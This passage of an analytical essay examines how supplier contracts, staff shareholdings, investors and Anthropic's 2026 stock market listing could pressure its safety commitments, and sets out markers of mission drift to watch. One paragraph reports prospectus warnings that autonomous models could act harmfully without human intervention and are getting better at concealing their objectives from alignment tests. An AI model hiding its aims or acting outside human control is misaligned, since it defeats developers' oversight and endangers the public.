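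The share sale reduced some of this leverage. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion in cash that Anthropic could previously have drawn only by meeting conditions, and Google's remaining conditional funding fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. But the revenue targets are blacked out in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell whether a three-month delay would cause Anthropic to miss one.

An assessor should also read what the suppliers publish. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and finds eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. According to the same report, Amazon's quarterly report discloses a credit facility for Anthropic that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity and closes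 thirty months after the listing. Until it closes, Anthropic has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Amazon that an assessor would miss by looking only at the size of Amazon's stake.

### What the staff own

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The average of $44 million each may mislead, because each of the seven founders owns more than $20 billion. If the estimate includes them, the other employees average at most about $17 million, and recent recruits presumably have much less.

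Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Their remaining shares tie their wealth to the company and give them a reason to oppose a costly delay for safety reasons.

Wealth can also make employees more willing to object. Someone who has already sold $2 million of shares can afford to resign over a reckless decision, while a colleague with a mortgage and unsold shares may not be able to. Before the listing, speaking out could cost employees most of what they owned, as it nearly did for Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. An assessor should therefore watch whether resignations and internal criticism increase as staff become free to sell.

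### What outsiders can establish about OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. In June 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, and Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. Most of what is known about its contracts comes from its suppliers.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts the face value of OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of this is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, together roughly three-quarters of the total. Most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so it is unclear whether they are much easier to leave than Anthropic's or just as binding.

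There is no reliable figure for what OpenAI must pay within a year, so the 60% ratio can't be calculated for it. A cruder measure compares each company's contracts with the money it raised. OpenAI's contracts are about six times the $122 billion funding round it announced in March 2026. Anthropic's are 5.7 times what its share sale raised, according to the same tracker, which counts fewer of Anthropic's commitments than the prospectus does. The ratios look similar, but OpenAI has had eight more months to spend its money, and outsiders can't see how much is left.

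| Source of pressure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for new money | $70.7 billion due in a year; $117 billion from the share sale | Payments due in a year not published |
| Conditions on funding | $10 billion left from Google; targets blacked out | Mostly undisclosed |
| Computing suppliers | At least $276 billion owed to three cloud companies | About $550 billion contracted with two companies |
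| Staff shares | Estimated $232 billion | No published total |

Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft has a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI and kept the right to use its models and products until 2032, but gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power. Giving up that right matters more for the board's independence than the usage rights do, because in 2023 OpenAI had no other supplier to turn to. An assessor should check for later amendments before relying on either term.

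The need for new money probably puts more pressure on OpenAI than on Anthropic, because OpenAI still has to raise its capital in private rounds. OpenAI is certainly harder to check. For example, the value of Greg Brockman's stake became public only because he had to testify about it.

### Amodei's memo about Gulf money

In a leaked 2025 memo to staff, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected accusations of hypocrisy because he had written in a 2024 essay that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

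He also wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give investors "some soft power, making it a bit harder to resist these things". He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to other requests to get the largest possible sums. He proposed to see how much it could raise without agreeing to them, which he thought would probably still be many billions, and then to "hold firm if they ask".

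The memo is strong evidence that the pressure exists. Amodei was writing to colleagues, had nothing to gain by admitting the pressure, and described it before any known dispute had arisen. The memo is also some evidence that he was candid with his staff. It is much weaker evidence that the investors obtained anything. State-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi have since invested, but Anthropic is not publicly known to have granted any request from them. Outsiders also cannot check whether it resisted pressure from them, because any refused request would probably have stayed private too.

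### Whether Amazon shaped Anthropic's position on SB 1047

The critic who compiled the long list of complaints against Anthropic thinks the company has already given in to such pressure once. SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities and to be able to shut down the training of an advanced model. The critic says Anthropic lobbied very hard against this section, which would have affected Amazon but hardly affected Anthropic.

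In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) asked the state Assembly for six main changes to the bill, two of which would have helped cloud companies. One would have deleted the identity checks, which the company said duplicated "existing federal requirements" and had nothing to do with developers' safety. The claim of duplication was weaker than it sounded, because the federal government had proposed a rule on checking foreign cloud customers that January but had not completed it. The other change would have deleted a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models.

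Anthropic's letter to the governor that August counts against the claim that Amazon was directing its position. In it, Anthropic (2024) noted that the identity checks were still in the bill, but judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that the remaining burdens would probably be manageable. The critic answers that Anthropic never formally supported the bill, which let it tell Amazon one thing and its staff another. That is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any letter short of a full endorsement.

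Anthropic also had its own reasons to object. It buys a great deal of computing power and sells AI models, so a rule on uniform prices would have affected it directly. Most of its July letter was about enforcement against developers like itself.

The documents therefore show that Anthropic asked for something that would have helped Amazon, but not that Amazon asked for it or that Anthropic would have acted differently with another investor. No message, meeting record or named witness has provided evidence of either. The claim is plausible but poorly supported, and an assessor should not count it as an established case of investor influence.

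### The case that money buys independence

Anthropic's defenders can argue that raising money made it harder to pressure. A company with $117 billion from a share sale can refuse an investor who offers $5 billion with conditions. A company that buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others is also less vulnerable to pressure from a supplier than OpenAI was in 2023, when a single partner supplied the servers and much of the money. On the day of the listing, Amodei said it put Anthropic "in a stronger financial position" and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

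Money also pays for safety research on the most capable models. Commercial success gives a company standing with governments and makes rivals more likely to copy its safety practices. In 2025 Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had kept testing its models for dangerous behaviour while being "a profitable and fast-growing company".

Commercial success was part of Anthropic's plan from the start. The company had shareholders from its first year, and in 2023 it argued publicly that serious safety research needed frontier models, which are expensive. Rising revenue is therefore not in itself evidence of drift.

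The argument that having many funders helps a company survive and resist pressure from any one of them is convincing, but all the funders want growth. Ten suppliers may compete to sell chips to Anthropic, but none of them gains if it buys fewer, so having many suppliers does little to protect a decision to slow down. The expected benefit to safety also has to be visible in what the company does. If spending on computing doubles and the share that goes to safety research falls, the money has bought something other than the promised benefit.

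### Telling influence from opportunity

Suppliers have contractual rights, but as Zinner points out, this does not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Showing influence requires evidence of a request or threat, a change of course that followed it, and some reason to doubt that the company would have made the change anyway.

| Episode | Request or threat | Change of course | Other explanation |
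|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI's board, 2023 | Pressed for Altman's return; offered staff jobs | Board reinstated him | Staff loyalty to Altman |
| Gulf investors and Anthropic, 2025 | None known, though Amodei expected some | No known concession | Not needed |
| Amazon and SB 1047, 2024 | None known | None shown | Anthropic's own interests |

Only the first episode meets the standard, and even there the staff might have forced the board out without Microsoft's help.

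The most useful cases are those where a funder and the company want opposite things. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic campaigns to limit those sales. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That is decent evidence that the investment had not stopped him from speaking out. Nvidia has since bought more shares. If Anthropic now went quiet about chip exports but kept campaigning on everything else, and could point to no new facts to explain the change, that would be better evidence of a funder's influence than anything on record about Amazon.

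## What a stock market listing changes

Nvidia and Google can tell Anthropic's leaders privately what they want. Since 19 November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has also been able to respond to the company's decisions by buying or selling its shares. Founder control blocks most of the pressures from a listing that depend on shareholder votes, but neither founder control nor PBC status gives much protection against the others, which work through money, law and publicity.

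### How the pressure reaches managers

A company receives nothing when investors trade its shares with one another, so a falling price doesn't directly reduce what it can spend on safety. But it does reduce the value of the staff's shares and the amount the company could raise by selling more. Having 50.1% of the vote protects the Anthropic founders' jobs, but each founder holds about 240 million shares and so loses $240 million on paper every time the price falls by $1.

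Quarterly results add a deadline for meeting profit forecasts. Suppose Maria's arsenic-testing company lists, and analysts expect a profit of $10 million in a quarter. If it is on course for $9.8 million two weeks before the quarter ends, Maria can close the gap by postponing $200,000 of spending on well tests. She intends to do those tests later, but the next quarter begins with a backlog and a new forecast to meet.

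Many executives admit they would give up some of their company's value for the sake of reported earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project even if the company lost some value as a result, and 78% would give up some value for smoother earnings. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate a habit that reflects badly on them.

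*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that workers at American workplaces were injured more often when their company just met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts than when it missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts also tended to have heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This may be the most relevant of the studies for AI companies because it concerns safety work that customers don't see.

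Researchers disagree about whether frequent reporting reduces investment. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and found a large fall in investment. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017) found no such effect in Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Fewer than 10% of the British companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. British quarterly reports could be brief and mostly descriptive, which may explain the different results.

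The date when people can sell their shares is another deadline, because they gain from a high share price at that point. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that growth in investment, including research spending, slowed in quarters when a chief executive's shares were due to vest, or become saleable. Companies had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions could not explain the timing. Founder control doesn't remove the incentive to raise the share price before selling, and at Anthropic that incentive also applies to thousands of employees.

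Activist investors buy a stake and campaign for changes, usually by threatening to replace directors. They can't win such a vote at Anthropic while the founders stay united, but they can publish a critical letter or persuade other shareholders to sell. Activism isn't always harmful. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found that companies targeted by hedge funds cut their research spending but produced more and better-cited patents over the next five years. This suggests that some of the spending was wasteful, but safety research has no measure comparable to patent counts that would show whether a cut did harm.

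Anthropic has less reason to fear a hostile takeover than any other pressure from a listing. The founders can vote down a bid, and PBC law lets the directors refuse a high price for the sake of the mission. Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016) found that companies with unequal voting shares were less likely to be taken over than similar companies with one class of share, and had fewer short-term institutional investors and fewer analysts following them. Analysts will follow Anthropic however its votes are divided, because it is so large.

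Investors need a minimum stake to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting the public benefit, but once the company is listed, anyone who lost money because it misled the market can bring a securities claim. People who bought shares traceable to a misleading prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If an accident lowers the share price, investors can compare what the company said about safety with what it did to support a claim.

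Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled such a case in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

A stock market listing gives executives a reason to avoid false claims about safety, and also to avoid precise ones. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague optimism, so a lawyer would rather the company say "we take safety seriously" than give a number and a date. An assessor should watch for commitments that become less specific after a listing.

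Compulsory disclosure is the one change that mostly helps outsiders. A listed company has to publish audited accounts and disclose important contracts and major events. Its directors and senior executives must also report their trades and gifts of the company's shares within two business days, so outsiders will be able to see whether Dario and Daniela Amodei start transferring the shares they have pledged to charity.

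| Channel | Founder control | PBC status |
|---|---|---|
| Daily share price | Protects founders' jobs, not staff wealth | Little effect |
| Quarterly results | Leaders can miss a forecast and stay | Legal cover for the choice |
| Saleable shares | No effect | No effect |
| Activist investors | Blocks them while founders agree | Helps directors refuse |
| Takeover bids | Blocks them while founders agree | Directors need not take the best price |
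| Securities lawsuits | No effect | No effect |
| Compulsory disclosure | Exempts the company from some board rules, not from reporting | Adds a report on the public benefit |

### What happened to companies that listed

Companies that list differ from those that don't, so comparing them directly can mislead. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared 1,488 American companies that completed a listing with 323 that filed for one and then withdrew. Because withdrawal could itself be a sign of trouble, Bernstein used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing. A falling market leads some companies to withdraw but shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of their research years later.

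The companies that listed produced about as many patents as before, but later inventors cited those patents roughly 40% less than if the companies had stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies made up some of the loss by hiring new people and buying other firms. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers whose jobs are secure respond less to the market.

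That last finding gives some support to founder control, but the departures suggest a risk for Anthropic. If safety researchers leave once they can sell their shares, the company could lose the people most willing to object, even if it replaces them quickly.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. Private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year, while listed ones invested 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

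Later work challenged this result. In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns, which cover a more representative set of companies and record research spending. After adjusting for other differences, they found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research. Companies also shifted investment towards research after listing and away from it when they went private. Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed ones did. When a project needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to a listed company.

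The gas drillers are probably the better comparison, because AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, which a listing supplies. But none of these studies treats high investment as a possible harm. Anthropic's mission may sometimes require it to build more slowly, so faster development funded by a listing could count as success in an investment study but as drift in an assessment of the company's purpose.

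Evidence on pollution is more relevant, since most of the damage falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) used American greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private companies polluted less and were less likely to incur environmental penalties than comparable listed ones. However, private companies backed by professional investment firms did no better than listed ones.

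Anthropic belonged in the second group long before it listed, because it had already raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who expected a return. The listing may therefore have changed less than it appeared to. Shive and Forster also found that listed companies had lower emissions when mutual funds owned more of their shares and when their boards were larger. This fits the idea that outside scrutiny can reduce harm to the public, though it is only a correlation.

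### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a listing, and published the prospectus on 26 October. It sold 980 million shares at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.34 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The private sale to suppliers and partners raised another $26 billion, NPR reported. The previous record for a public offering was SpaceX's $75 billion in June.

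The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reported that they closed at $81.91 five days later, after falling as low as $75.61. They then recovered, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reported an all-time high on 3 December.

Anthropic's reported losses are a poor reason to think that it can't afford a delay. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss of about $80 billion in the first half came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, as the shares became more valuable. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months.

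Anthropic tells buyers on the cover page of its prospectus about the balancing duty that PBC law places on its directors. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) claims that a listed Anthropic will be beholden "first and foremost" to shareholders. Given the balancing duty, this is wrong as a description of the directors' legal duty, though it may turn out to be right about their behaviour.

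Warning investors about possible safety delays was useful, because shareholders who later object to one can't easily say that nobody told them. The warning doesn't commit the company to any particular delay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the shares. The final price showed little sign of a large discount. Investors may have accepted the mission and wanted the shares anyway, or they may have assumed the mission would never cost them much. These two groups would behave very differently during a long delay.

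Nolan reports that risk warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could undermine that research. The company also says models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

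Such warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, but the specific ones are still useful. If a company has told investors that its alignment tests may become less reliable, it will find it harder to rely on a clean test result without explaining why it trusts that result.

Amodei made a stronger statement on the day of the listing. In remarks that NPR quoted, he promised that Anthropic would train and release models only as fast as it could be confident of their safety and of people's control over them, and he said that neither commercial nor political pressure would change this. The statement goes further than the current RSP because it covers training as well as release and makes no exception for what rivals do.

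Amodei didn't say who must have confidence in a system, or how much. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents pacing, apart from the embedded evaluators, as something the whole industry would have to do together. An assessor should record Amodei's statement as a promise and note that it conflicts with the more cautious position in the prospectus.

### Whether disclosure can make up for the pressure

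Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press the company. He also thinks founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the Trust. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, but a falling stock price would make founders and employees poorer, which could give them a reason to act against the Trust.

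Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries that sudden wealth among the staff will "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". She also told Ortutay that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead American companies to reconsider their guardrails. That pressure would exist without a listing, but quarterly figures would make lost customers more visible.

Some of the cultural change came earlier too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. Any study of its culture after November 2026 will need a baseline from before that date, or it will attribute the effects of rapid hiring to the stock market listing.

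Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, is more hopeful about disclosure. He told Ortutay that the incentive to be open could be as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards, because "a lot of people are going to be asking questions" and companies want investors' trust. Some evidence already supports this. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, so outsiders know roughly what it owes its suppliers, but they still can't work out the same figure for OpenAI. Anthropic also announced in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for faster AI research.

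The weakness in Gadinis's argument is that investors ask about risks to their investment, rather than risks to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the prospectus for including little about risks to everyone else. An accident that led to lawsuits or lost customers would hurt investors too, but they could escape the consequences if the victims could never trace the harm to the company, or if it arrived long after most of today's investors had sold their shares. No rule requires a company to report how much it spends on safety or how often managers overruled a tester.

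Gadinis himself notes that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Ortutay explains that the fourth director chosen through the Trust can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Trust could therefore replace three directors on its own, but not the one whose vote would decide a dispute with the founders. Better disclosure might let outsiders see such a dispute, but it wouldn't let the trustees replace the fourth director without the committee's consent.

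Tallarita seems right about the next few quarters, and Gadinis seems right about what outsiders will be able to learn from them. Disclosure makes drift easier to detect, but it deters drift only if someone with power over the company objects to what it reveals. At Anthropic, that mostly means customers, governments and staff.

### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, then postponed the listing. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026, saying there was a lot to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

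This counts in Altman's favour by Karpf's standard, which is that a sufficiently worried chief executive would delay going public. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that the company was considering a 2027 listing while Altman held out for a higher valuation. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected. It was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September.

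Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but the delay in listing is weak evidence of his sincerity because it also suited OpenAI's finances. Private investors were still valuing the company while it waited, so the delay did not free it from the pressure to grow.

The Foundation elects OpenAI's directors, and a listing wouldn't by itself give shareholders that power. It would require the company to publish the contracts, payment dates and staff shareholdings that outsiders now have to guess at. The charter filed with the prospectus will show whether new investors got the Foundation's powers changed.

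### What to watch in the first years

Anthropic's shares lost 16% between the close on 19 November and the close on 24 November, before it had announced any delay, so a 4% fall after a safety decision would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movement. Even if the decision caused the fall, that would show what investors want, and evidence of mission drift has to come from how the company responds.

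The timing of policy changes is also easy to overinterpret. Suppose an assessor treats the two weeks before each quarterly report as suspicious, which covers 8 of the year's 52 weeks. If a company revises its safety policy five times a year at random, the chance that at least one revision falls in a suspicious week is

1 − (44 ÷ 52)⁵ ≈ 57%.

One such coincidence therefore means very little, but three out of five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time and would need an explanation.

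The list below is as of 5 December 2026. Its dates come from the companies' own commitments, the usual filing deadlines and reported plans, and some may change.

| When | What to watch | Would count for drift | Would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of February 2027 | Anthropic's next risk report, due within six months of August's | Late, or more material removed without a reason | On time, with doubts about thresholds stated publicly |
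| By about the end of March 2027 | Safety staff, spending and computing, in or alongside the first annual report | Safety's share falls while revenue grows, or the company stops giving figures | Safety's share holds or rises, even after a weak quarter |
| By June 2027 | The 100 or more employees moved to safety and security in November | Most have quietly returned to building models | Most are still there, or the company explains why the work is finished |
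| First half of 2027 | OpenAI's prospectus and charter | Weaker powers for the Foundation or its safety committee | Powers unchanged, and investors told that safety decisions may ignore their returns |
| Each results day in 2027 and 2028 | Changes to safety policies in the preceding two weeks | Repeated loosening that cites no new evidence | Tightening, or loosening announced well ahead with evidence that predates it |
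| At each major release | Delays, and what happens if the share price falls | A delay ends after a fall in the price, with the safety work unfinished | A delay lasts through a sharp fall or a missed forecast |
| By November 2027 | The Trust's vacancy, its choice of directors and its requests for outside review | Seats still empty, or a trustee or director replaced after opposing a release | Seats filled with people who have opposed management, and a critical review published |
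| Through 2028 | Embedded evaluators' access | Access narrowed after an unwelcome finding | Access kept after one, with the finding published |
| Through 2028 | Share sales and gifts by Anthropic's founders | Large sales for personal use and no completed gifts | Irrevocable transfers that keep pace with the 80% pledge |
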